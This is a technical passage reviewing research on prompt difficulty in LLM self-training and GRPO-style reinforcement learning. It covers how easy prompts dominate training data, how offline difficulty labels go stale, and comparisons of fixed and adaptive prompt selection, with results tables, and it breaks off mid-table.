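Keeping every correct rollout fills the training set with answers to easy prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes 7.2 correct answers on average, while one with a pass rate of 0.1 contributes 0.8. GRPO gives these two prompts equal total weight, and a typical offline filter would remove the easier one. The next table shows how a prompt's average contribution depends on which of its eight rollouts are kept.

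| Pass rate | Every correct answer | At most four correct answers | At most one correct answer | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Capping the number of answers kept per prompt reduces the bias without removing it. ReST-EM keeps at most 10 of its 32 solutions to a math problem, which lowers the ratio between these two prompts from 9 to about 3. Keeping one answer per prompt, as some versions of RAFT do, lowers it to less than 2 but discards most of the correct answers. Training on pairs of correct and wrong answers is different, because a prompt with only correct answers produces no pairs.

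In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias against hard problems in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of model-written solutions. In the part they studied, GPT-3.5 had attempted each MATH training problem an equal number of times, and a filter had removed the solutions with wrong answers. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in MATH but only 10.5 percent of the remaining solutions, and 51.1 percent of its problems had no remaining solution.

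Koh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in STaR itself. Over ten rounds on a set of science questions, the model trained on hard ones only once or twice but on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91 percent of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 72 percent of those in the least-trained quarter were still in theirs.

### Removing easy tasks from fine-tuning data

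The simplest remedy is to remove the easy prompts, as an offline filter does. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with software-repair tasks in *SWE-Master*. Two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task between 3 and 12 times, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from their successful attempts. This was not strictly self-training, because the answers came from teacher models, but they were filtered in the same way.

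Song and colleagues trained a model on successful attempts from tasks that the teachers sometimes solved and sometimes failed. It solved 57.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 54.2 percent when they sampled at random from all successful attempts. Tasks the teachers never solved had no successful attempts to include, so the difference between the two datasets was that the first left out tasks the teachers always solved.

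The gain of 3.6 points corresponds to 18 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The filter was also imprecise for tasks with few attempts. If the teachers solve a task 80 percent of the time, they have a 51 percent chance of solving it in three out of three attempts, in which case the filter removes it. The labels also describe the teachers' ability, so some tasks that were easy for them may still have been useful to the student.

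### Generating more answers to hard prompts

Tong and colleagues kept the easy prompts and collected more answers to the hard ones. They tried two rules, both using solutions from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a math model already trained with reinforcement learning. Uniform samples until every problem has 40 correct solutions. Prop2Diff makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for each easy problem. Both rules stop after a maximum number of attempts.

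They compared these datasets with one built from an equal number of attempts per problem. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Model fine-tuned | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

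Correcting the bias helped the two weaker models by 3 to 4.5 points and the two stronger ones by about 1 point or less. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. On GSM8K, where most problems are easy, Prop2Diff slightly lowered accuracy for all four models. Adding just one solution per hard problem to the equal-attempts dataset barely helped on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many solutions.

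The datasets were the same size, but they took very different amounts of compute to generate. Collecting 40 correct solutions takes about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 0.9, 400 at 0.1 and 4,000 at 0.01. Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million solutions, which took the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 processor. They argue that this is acceptable because other developers can reuse the dataset, but that argument is weaker for self-training, where the model needs new solutions every round.

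Hard prompts also yield worse solutions, because when a model rarely solves a problem by sound reasoning, a larger share of its correct answers come from luck. When Koh and colleagues changed STaR to favor hard questions, flawed reasoning behind correct answers became about 9 percent more common, as graded by GPT-4o. Zelikman and colleagues found in 2022 that sampling at higher temperatures also produced more correct answers with bad reasoning and led to worse models.

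### AdaSTaR and HS-STaR

Koh and colleagues designed AdaSTaR to spread training more evenly across questions without giving a weak model too many hard ones. For each question, the program records the round in which it last sampled the question and the share of answers that were correct. Each round, it starts with the questions sampled least recently, taking the hardest first when there is a tie, and stops once it has enough correct answers. The records require no extra answers from the model, but they can become outdated before a question is sampled again.

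A second rule slows this rotation while the model is weak. If the program samples m questions and the model's training accuracy is α, it updates the records of only the first mα² questions. At an accuracy of 0.5, it updates a quarter of the records. The other questions stay near the front of the queue, so the program soon samples them again. Since the queue puts harder questions first, the repeated questions tend to be easier ones. At an accuracy of 0.9, the program updates 81 percent of the records and repeats few questions.

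With small Llama and Qwen models, AdaSTaR had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on all six datasets. It averaged 77.8 percent, compared with 75.9 for STaR without restarts. Koh and colleagues also report that it used 58.6 percent less compute on average than the most accurate competing method on each dataset. They counted compute up to each method's best round, so a competitor that gained a fraction of a point very late would be counted as using much more compute.

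Without the rule for weak models, average accuracy fell to 68.3 percent, below ordinary STaR without restarts, although training was spread about as evenly. Most of the drop came from the causal reasoning dataset, but accuracy on the other five datasets also fell by an average of 2.7 points. Training more on neglected questions was therefore harmful when the model was too weak for them.

HS-STaR instead concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Feng Xiong and colleagues define boundary problems as those the model solves between 12.5 and 87.5 percent of the time. HS-STaR labels each problem using three rollouts. It labels a problem easy if all three answers are correct and the model that judges the steps rates the reasoning highly, and too hard if all three are wrong and the reasoning gets a low rating. It then uses the remaining rollouts, an average of five for every problem in the full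 set, on the boundary problems. If half the problems are boundary problems, each of those gets ten more rollouts.

HS-STaR's average of 47.5 percent after three rounds depended on this choice of problems. Spending the remaining rollouts only on easy problems gave 44.2 percent, and spending them on the hardest gave 42.2 percent, both worse than giving every problem the same number of rollouts. *DART-Math* seems to conflict with these results because more solutions to the hardest problems helped there, but it used a stronger model that could solve almost all of them with enough attempts, while HS-STaR depends on the policy's own correct solutions.

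The training method also favors boundary problems. HS-STaR trains with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt. The table of kept answers shows that such pairs are most common near a pass rate of 0.5 and that a prompt the policy always or never solves produces none. The experiments are therefore better evidence about self-training with pairs than about fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

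### Memorized rationales and shrinking gains

Self-training usually improves a model most in the first round. Singh and colleagues saw only small gains after that on MATH, and on a smaller set of programming problems, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily in both cases, which suggests overfitting.

Additional rounds, which use new solutions from the improved model, can still raise accuracy somewhat more than generating more solutions from the original model. When Singh and colleagues generated three times as many solutions and fine-tuned once, the large PaLM 2 model reached 40.3 percent on MATH. With the usual number of solutions per round, it reached 41 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three.

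Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, found a more specific reason why STaR can stall. Because STaR takes many gradient steps on one set of rationales, the model can memorize them. It then writes the same rationales in the next round, so the filter returns almost the same training set.

They trained a PaLM 2 model on 27 reasoning tasks, most with only 150 training questions. By the end of training, STaR's average loss on a complete rationale was below 0.06 on every task and below 0.01 on 19 of them. At a loss of 0.06, the model has about a 94 percent chance of reproducing a whole rationale word for word. More than 8 percent of the training questions still had no valid rationale, and on GSM8K about 20 percent had none.

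Phan and colleagues' alternative, TRICE, stores one rationale per question. At each step, the current model writes a new rationale for every question in the batch. If the new rationale is correct, it replaces the stored one. If not, the model trains on the old one. Every question with a stored rationale therefore counts equally, which corresponds to the version of EM that divides by the pass rate. Rationales for hard questions can still become outdated, since a question with a pass rate of 0.1 gets a new one only about once every ten attempts.

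A further adjustment uses the wrong answers. As the model becomes more accurate, the program gives less weight to new correct rationales and penalizes incorrect ones more heavily. If the model solves 90 percent of the questions in a batch, a new correct rationale has a weight of about 0.1. Like GRPO's baseline, this keeps questions the model has already mastered from dominating the updates.

| Method | 27 reasoning tasks | GSM8K |
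|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| New correct samples at every step | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the adjustment | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The simplest of these methods also did best on GSM8K. At every step, the model writes four new rationales per question and is trained on the correct ones. This method beat STaR by 24 points with the same kind of filter, so most of STaR's disadvantage on GSM8K probably came from how it generated and reused its rationales. Phan and colleagues adjusted only a set of numbers placed before the prompt, not the model's own parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary fine-tuning.

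New problems don't entirely prevent the gains from shrinking. HS-STaR's experiments used 7,500 new problems in each round, but the score for ordinary self-training with DPO rose from 44.2 to 45.1 and then to 45.7 percent. With HS-STaR's extra sampling on boundary problems, the scores were 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 percent.

### Comparisons with GRPO

If self-training generates new answers often enough, it becomes very similar to reinforcement learning, except that it doesn't use wrong answers. Wei Xiong and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. Their comparison includes a version of Reinforce, an older policy-gradient method, that gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1 without subtracting the group's average reward.

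| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce without unanimous groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO with the Qwen model and 0.8 behind with the Llama model. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen sharply. Training only on successes had concentrated its probability on a few ways of solving each problem, so it explored fewer alternatives. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities kept the entropy higher and improved results later in training.

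The Reinforce results suggest that wrong answers can also do harm. Removing groups in which every answer was wrong gave the largest improvement on the Llama model, while removing groups in which every answer was correct helped little. Wei Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring both kinds of group, especially the all-wrong ones.

One of the paper's experiments complicates this explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer in a unanimous group a weight of zero, but adding this step to Reinforce didn't improve the reward. Ignoring those groups therefore can't be enough, and the way each method weights mixed groups, or averages over the batch, must also matter.

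HS-STaR came equally close to GRPO, averaging 48.2 percent on six math benchmarks when starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 48.4 for SimpleRL, a published model trained with GRPO. Self-training on correct answers alone reached 45.9, and self-training with DPO reached 47.0. Feng Xiong and colleagues trained the self-training models themselves but used SimpleRL's released checkpoint, so differences in training data or compute could account for some of the gap. HS-STaR also used a model that scores reasoning steps, while SimpleRL did not.

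## Why difficulty labels go stale

Self-training samples new answers in every round, so its filter is never more than one round out of date. An offline filter's labels keep aging until training ends. The argument against filtering only once has four premises:

1. A prompt's difficulty depends on the policy that attempts it.
2. Training changes the policy enough to move many prompts into or out of the chosen band.
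3. Training on the misplaced prompts, or without the ones the filter wrongly excludes, has a cost.
4. Updating the selection costs less than that.

Measuring pass rates can establish the first two premises. Establishing the third and fourth requires comparing training runs, because training on a stale list could still produce a good model.

The first premise follows from the definition of a pass rate. Sha and colleagues found a mismatch between a smaller and a larger model's scores, which illustrates it. The main exception is a broken prompt whose verifier rejects every answer, so its pass rate is 0 for any policy. The second premise depends on how training changes pass rates and by how much.

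### Practice, transfer and forgetting

It helps to measure these changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The log-odds are 0 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 1.39 at 0.8 and −1.39 at 0.2. They have no upper or lower limit, so when a prompt's pass rate is near 0 or 1, its log-odds can keep changing even when the pass rate barely does.

**Direct practice** raises the pass rate of a prompt that the policy trains on. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, work out the simplest case, in which each prompt has its own parameter and affects no other. With an advantage equal to the reward minus the mean, a step of size η changes the log-odds by

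η·p(1 − p)

A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore gains 4.4 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.06, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0 gains nothing. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)) and reduces the ratio to 2.1.

Bay and Yearick simulated this case with 6,000 independent prompts whose starting pass rates came from a real math dataset. After 150 steps of GRPO with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99, and all eight answers in most groups received the same score. A real model would not improve so evenly, because some prompts are too hard for it and all of them share its parameters.

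**Transfer** is improvement on one prompt that comes from training on others. Decugis and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on software-repair tasks. Its average pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks, and from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified that it had never trained on. Partway through the run, the model also did as well on training tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had already practiced. Transfer therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. The model never trains on a prompt that offline filtering discards, so that prompt's difficulty label can go out of date only through transfer.

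Practice can matter more when a developer repeats a small set of problems many times. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, the training problems kept getting easier for the model, with its success rate on them rising from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while its accuracy on 500 other problems stayed at around 72 percent.

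**Forgetting** lowers a problem's pass rate. Jinkun Chen and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 976 benchmark problems before and after training a model. The trained model failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems it had solved at least once before training, and it solved 38 of the 265 it had never solved.

Luck can explain many of these changes, since a problem solved once in 256 attempts may easily go unsolved in the next 256. But 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers before training. If a problem's pass rate had stayed the same, five successes across both sets of attempts would all fall in the first set only 3 percent of the time. Five successes in 256 is a pass rate of 2 percent, so a typical offline filter would probably have discarded some of these problems before training.

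*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains forgetting theoretically. It models training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that all prompts share. Suppose one strategy solves 80 of 100 prompts, a second solves only the other 20, and the policy uses each half the time. Every prompt then has a pass rate of 0.5. If training raises the first strategy's share to 90 percent, the average pass rate rises to 0.74, but the pass rate of the second strategy's 20 prompts falls to 0.1. The paper proves that once strategies have specialized, any update that raises the average must lower the pass rate of some prompt.

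### If every prompt gains the same amount

Suppose a developer keeps prompts with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, and training then adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success on every prompt in the original pool, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The last two columns of the table assume groups of eight rollouts.

| Pass rate at the start | Filter's decision | Pass rate later | Chance of a mixed group at the start | Chance later |
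|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Discard | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.06 | Discard | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | Keep | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | Keep | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | Keep | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The prompt that started at 0.8 is still on the list, although about two in three of its groups now give no reward signal. The prompt that started at 0.06 would now be more than twice as likely as the first to give a mixed group, but the policy never trains on it.

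Suppose a filter keeps prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, and training then improves the model so that the prompts now in that range are those that started between about 0.05 and 0.47. If the starting pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 55 percent of the kept prompts would now be above the range, and about 35 percent of the prompts now inside it would be ones the filter had discarded.

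The gain of 1.5 is an assumption, but a long run can produce a gain of about that size. The rise in average pass rate from 0.44 to 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified is an increase of 1.45 in log-odds.

An equal gain for every prompt would also leave their order unchanged. The old labels would be wrong as pass rates but still correct as a ranking, and a developer could repair them by measuring the average gain on a small sample. Real prompts move less uniformly. Decugis and colleagues describe the change over a stretch of training as

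log-odds after = Λ + ν × (log-odds before) + noise

Here Λ is the shift that all prompts share. The stretch, ν, is above 1 when easy prompts gain more than hard ones and below 1 when hard prompts gain more. The noise term accounts for differences between prompts that started out equally difficult. In those runs it grew in proportion to the shift, so more training also scrambles the ranking more.

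In the software-repair run that did not divide by the standard deviation, ν was 1.23. With a shift of 1.5, the prompt that starts at 0.06 then rises only to 0.13 and has a 68 percent chance of a mixed group, compared with 87 percent in the table. The prompt that starts at 0.8 rises to 0.96, and its chance falls to 27 percent. A ν above 1 therefore makes labels go stale faster on easy prompts and more slowly on hard ones. When the training program divided by the mean reward instead, ν was about 1 or slightly lower.

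### How far pass rates move in real runs

In Jinkun Chen and colleagues' run on MATH, the share of training problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. A filter that removed these easy problems at the start would have kept 84 percent of the pool. By the end, at least 48 percent of the original pool, or more than half of the kept problems, would also have become easy, assuming that the smaller pool trained the model in much the same way.

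Changes on easier problems can be smaller and less regular. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 grade-school math problems from GSM8K during GRPO training. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, a gain of only about 0.7 in the log-odds of the average. About half of the problems ended at least 0.125 away from their starting pass rate, and 53 percent reversed direction at least once by that amount. A difference of 0.125 is one success in eight, so sampling noise could produce many of these individual changes, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in the average over so many problems.

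In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured each prompt's usefulness directly, by the size of the gradient it produced, adjusted for answer length. They sorted prompts into high, low and zero usefulness, and many changed class between steps 500 and 1,000. Prompts chosen using records from the previous stretch of training also gave smaller gradients than those chosen using measurements of the current policy. Those records were newer than an offline label would be at the same point in a run, so the second premise holds well beyond the first few steps.

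### Estimates that update and still fall behind

In *DARE* (May 2026), Zhou and colleagues tested how well several difficulty estimates keep up with a changing policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 35,500 math problems, favoring prompts with estimated pass rates near 0.5. They compared seven selection methods: random choice and six estimators. Three of the estimators use embeddings, the entropy of the policy's answers, or the policy's own judgment of difficulty. The other three use stored rollouts:

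- The *previous failure rate* is the share of a prompt's stored rollouts that failed.
- The *Bayesian estimate* counts successes and failures but halves the weight of old counts with each update.
- DARE's own estimate weights each stored rollout by its importance ratio, w, with limits on extreme values.

With r as the reward, DARE estimates the failure rate as

Σ w(1 − r) / Σ w

Suppose one stored rollout is correct and three are wrong, so the old failure rate is 0.75. If the current policy is three times as likely to generate the correct rollout as the old policy was, and half as likely to generate each wrong one, the weights are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimated failure rate for the current policy is the wrong rollouts' share of the total weight, which is 1.5/4.5, or about 0.33.

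The errors of every estimator except DARE's began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. These errors exceeded 0.25, compared with about 0.17 from sampling noise. The next table shows how far the chosen prompts' pass rates were from the target and how accurate the trained models were on 500 MATH problems.

| Basis for choosing prompts | Average distance from 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.372 | 67.4% |
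| Policy's own judgment | 0.369 | 69.8% |
| Entropy | 0.312 | 69.0% |
| Previous failure rate | 0.299 | 67.9% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.284 | 69.7% |
| Embeddings | 0.278 | 69.4% |
| DARE's estimate | 0.189 | 69.8% |
| Fresh rollouts (reference) | 0.169 | — |

All six estimators update during training, so Zhou and colleagues didn't measure a label frozen at the start, which would presumably become even less accurate. Old data can't fully explain the growing errors, because errors also grew for the embedding method, which tries a fresh set of reference prompts at every step, and for the entropy and judgment methods, which query the current policy. Training may have pushed more pass rates toward 0 and 1, which would increase the error of any estimator that tends to predict middling values.

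Better estimates sped up learning per step but had little effect on final accuracy, which ranged from 67.4 to 69.8 percent, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. The prompts chosen using the policy's own estimates were almost as far from 0.5 as random ones, yet the model trained on them tied for the highest accuracy. Prompt selection was not the only difference between runs, since some filled half of each batch with stored rollouts, while those using the previous failure rate and the Bayesian estimate trained only on new ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection mainly speeds up training.

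Their complete method therefore also gives easy prompts fewer rollouts and a small penalty for long answers, and gives hard prompts extra rollouts with hints from earlier successes. This raised accuracy to 72.6 percent. Selection alone achieved less than half of that gain over random choice. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an average gain of 10 points over GRPO, but this figure is unreliable because the GRPO scores are identical to the smaller model's on all four benchmarks, which looks like a mistake.

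DARE's weights can also be used to measure how quickly stored rollouts lose their value. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the number of rollouts when all the weights are equal. In the example above it is 2.1, so the four old rollouts are worth about two new ones. In a test with 200 prompts and at most eight effective rollouts each, 89 percent of the prompts had an effective size of at least three, but only 46 percent reached five.

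### Evidence that labels persist

Some difficulty labels may stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and recorded which prompts gave zero-variance groups on each pass through the data. More than 90 percent of the prompts with a zero-variance group on a given pass had already had one on an earlier pass. Of the prompts with an earlier zero-variance group, about 80 percent had one again and 20 percent gave a mixed group. They conclude that uninformative prompts tend to stay uninformative. The abstract of a workshop version of the paper limits this claim to "near future epochs", where an epoch is one pass.

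The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts any prompt that had a zero-variance group on at least one earlier pass. With groups of eight, a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.9 produces a zero-variance group 43 percent of the time. After five passes, it has a 94 percent chance of having produced at least one, even though most of its groups are mixed.

A prompt picked at random late in the run would also have had roughly an 80 percent chance of a zero-variance group, since only about 20 percent of all prompts gave mixed groups by then. A prompt's history may be more informative earlier in training, when mixed groups are more common.

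The measurement also combines prompts that the policy always solves with those it always fails, and the two kinds should stay in their groups for different reasons. Once the policy has mastered a prompt, it will keep solving it unless it forgets how. *ReNCE* (2026) relies on this by permanently removing prompts whose pass rate exceeds 0.8, while prompts that fail its other difficulty checks can return later.

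A prompt that the model fails can become useful as the model improves, but many hard prompts change slowly. The hard prompts that Chakma and colleagues re-examined improved at about a ninth of the rate of easy ones. In Decugis and colleagues' software-repair run, the share of groups with no successes stopped falling at about 24 percent after step 200. Some of these prompts may be broken, in which case their labels will never go stale.

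Stale labels can also become accurate again. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, 81 to 84 percent of the GSM8K problems that left their initial difficulty band later returned to it, though noise would cause some problems near the edges of a band to leave and return.

Most difficulty labels can stay accurate while many still change, because even a low rate of change affects many prompts in a large pool. If a filter discards 5,000 prompts for giving zero-variance groups and 20 percent of them would give mixed groups on a later pass, the policy misses about 1,000 useful prompts on that pass. Most of the filter's decisions would still be right. The third premise concerns whether those 1,000 prompts would improve the final model.

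### What makes drift large or small

Labels have more time to go stale in a longer run, but they don't go stale at a constant rate. In Decugis and colleagues' runs, the shared gain per step fell about tenfold by steps 150 to 200, even though the learning rate stayed the same, so a label measured then should last longer than one measured at the start. Individual prompts can keep changing after the average slows, as they did between steps 500 and 1,000 in Wu and colleagues' run. Step counts are also hard to compare between studies. Jinkun Chen and colleagues took only 140 steps, but with 1,024 problems in each batch, they made about 20 passes over their dataset.

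**Learning rate.** In the simple model of direct practice, doubling the learning rate doubles the change in log-odds per step. Decugis and colleagues also assume that the shared shift depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The same labels can therefore be much less accurate after one run than after another of equal length, if the learning rates differ.

**Starting ability.** A gain of 1.5 in log-odds raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.82, but only from 0.99 to 0.998 or from 0.001 to 0.004. Labels for prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1 are therefore the least likely to become wrong, and labels for prompts near a threshold are the most likely. A policy that fails nearly everything, as Le and colleagues' larger model did at the start, may also change slowly at first, because few of its groups of responses give a reward signal.

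When the tasks in a pool need similar skills, training on some can raise pass rates across the pool and leave the tasks' difficulty ranking mostly unchanged. In a more varied pool, training on one kind of task may do little for another or even make it harder, so labels in one subject could go stale while those in another stay accurate. The filter also affects which labels go stale, because removing most of a subject's prompts removes much of the practice that could have made the discarded ones solvable.

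## Offline filtering tested against no filtering and adaptive selection

The third premise of the argument against filtering once is that stale labels lead to a worse model. Testing it takes at least three training runs that differ only in their prompts: one on the whole pool, one on a list filtered before training, and one on a selection updated during training. Filtering helps if the filtered list produces a better model than the whole pool, and stale labels do harm if the updated selection produces a better model than the filtered list. Bae and colleagues ran all three kinds with filters based on pass rates, as did Cui and colleagues. Most other experiments cover only one or two.

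### A run that stalled without a filter

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested an offline filter on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before training a 32-billion-parameter model. When they trained the smaller model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems, the average reward barely rose. The reward rose clearly when they kept only the problems that the starting model had solved one to four times in eight attempts.

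The two reward curves come from different sets of problems, so they don't show which model was better. Suppose the policy always solves or never solves 60 percent of the full set, and training raises its pass rate on the rest from 0.3 to 0.6. The average reward rises by 0.3 on the filtered list but by only 0.12 on the full set, even if the two runs produce identical models. Scores on the same held-out problems would allow a direct comparison, but Jaghouar and colleagues compare only the training rewards. The full-set run may have stalled, since groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward would have left few useful rollouts in each batch, but the curves can't show how much it stalled.

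For the main run, they filtered the data with the 7-billion-parameter model's labels, although the policy was QwQ-32B, a stronger model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They also discarded unanimous groups during training and kept sampling until each batch was full. This required extra rollouts, which suited their set-up because contributors' machines could generate them. Both filters were in use throughout the main run, so the effect of either one can't be determined from its results.

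### Fixed and updated labels on a 3-billion-parameter model

Bae and colleagues tested all three approaches on Qwen2.5-3B. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,100 solutions from a stronger model, then ran GRPO on math problems for 256 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. For the offline filter, they took labels from either the fine-tuned starting model or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the results in percent. The average also includes AMC and MinervaMath, which the table doesn't list separately.

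| Selection | Pass rates kept | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 57.2 | 22.2 | 3.3 | 26.3 |
| Offline, starting model's labels | 0.2 to 0.8 | 55.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| Offline, 7B model's labels | 0.2 to 0.8 | 59.6 | 23.9 | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Offline and ordered, starting model's labels | 0.2 to 0.8 | 57.0 | 24.9 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| Offline and ordered, 7B model's labels | 0.2 to 0.8 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
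| Adaptive | Above 0, below 1 | 60.8 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| Adaptive | 0.1 to 0.9 | 58.8 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Adaptive | 0.2 to 0.8 | 62.2 | 26.3 | 10.0 | 29.8 |
| Adaptive | 0.3 to 0.7 | 64.6 | 24.7 | 6.6 | 30.1 |
| Adaptive | 0.4 to 0.6 | 60.2 | 24.9 | 6.6 | 29.9 |
| Adaptive, six one-sided bands | Only one end cut off | 55.4–60.4 | 19.8–24.5 | 0–3.3 | 23.8–25.9 |

The highest average, 30.1, came from the best of five balanced bands tested for adaptive selection, while the offline filter was tested with only one band. With that same band, 0.2 to 0.8, adaptive selection scored 29.8, 1.4 points above the offline filter using the 7B model's labels and 3.5 points above the one using the starting model's labels.

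Filtering with the starting model's labels worked less well than the five-benchmark average suggests. The filtered model solved three of the 30 AIME problems and the unfiltered model solved one, a difference that adds 1.3 points to the filtered model's average. On the other four benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 30.4 and the unfiltered model 32.1.

The 7B model's labels may have worked better than the policy's own because they fitted the policy partway through training. Bae and colleagues found that the adaptively chosen batches were easier for the 7B model than for the starting policy, but harder than for the trained policy. For example, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end might have a pass rate of 0.5 for the 7B model, in the middle of the band. This fits the idea that labels from the starting model become outdated as the policy trains, though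 the experiment didn't test it separately.

The tests are too small to support a firm ranking. Given their sizes, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the models' results are independent. (This assumes 83 AMC problems, which fits the printed scores, although the paper lists 40.) The error is probably somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same problems, but this estimate leaves out differences between repeated training runs. The 1.4-point advantage over the 7B model's labels is well within the margin of error, while the 3.5-point advantage over the starting model's labels is more suggestive.

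The results for one-sided bands are a further sign of noise. Removing only the groups with no successes gave an average of 24.9, and removing only those with no failures gave 24.2, both below the 26.3 without a filter. Removing both kinds gave a reported average of 27.3, though the five scores in that row of the table average 28.1. With a reward of only 0 or 1, neither kind of group affects the policy, so replacing either should do no harm on average. Bae and colleagues argue instead that a balanced band works better because it both rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones in balance.

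Their reward may also explain part of the pattern, because it combined correctness with a format score and a language score, which measured the share of letters, symbols and spaces in the rollout. Sixteen correct answers can therefore receive slightly different totals. If their language scores range from 0.97 to 0.99 and everything else is equal, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of around ±1, as large as those between right and wrong answers. If the training program normalized the total reward this way, trivial differences in characters drove part of unfiltered GRPO's updates. A prompt that the policy had mastered since the offline filter ran would then have harmed training, whereas with a plain 0 or 1 reward it would only have wasted rollouts.

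Bae and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 37.3 before reinforcement learning and 39.6 after GRPO without a filter. Adaptive selection reached 39.9 when it removed only unanimous groups and 41.8 with a band of 0.3 to 0.7. This comparison did not include an offline filter, so it supports adaptive selection over no filtering but does not show how much stale labels lower performance.

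### Gains that disappeared with a larger model

Cui and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models on the MATH dataset. Their offline filters removed prompts that the starting model never solved, always solved, or both. Their adaptive method, Learning-Zone Energy, gives each prompt the score

(1 − p₀) × 4p(1 − p) × (1 + 0.3m)

where p₀ is the pass rate at the start, p is the current pass rate, and m is how far p has risen above its recent average. The method generates rollouts for every prompt in the active pool but updates the policy on only the 40 percent it selects.

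The formula uses a label that is fixed at the start of training. If two prompts both have a pass rate of 0.5 now, but one started at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the one that started lower scores nine times as high, apart from the effect of m. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the fixed label, so it may remain useful alongside a current one.

The scores below are percentages. The averages cover a held-out part of DAPO-MATH, a harder math dataset, and two sets of contest problems, AMC23 and AIME25.

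| Selection | 1.5B, DAPO-MATH | 1.5B, average | 7B, DAPO-MATH | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 32.6 | 44.8 | 47.5 |
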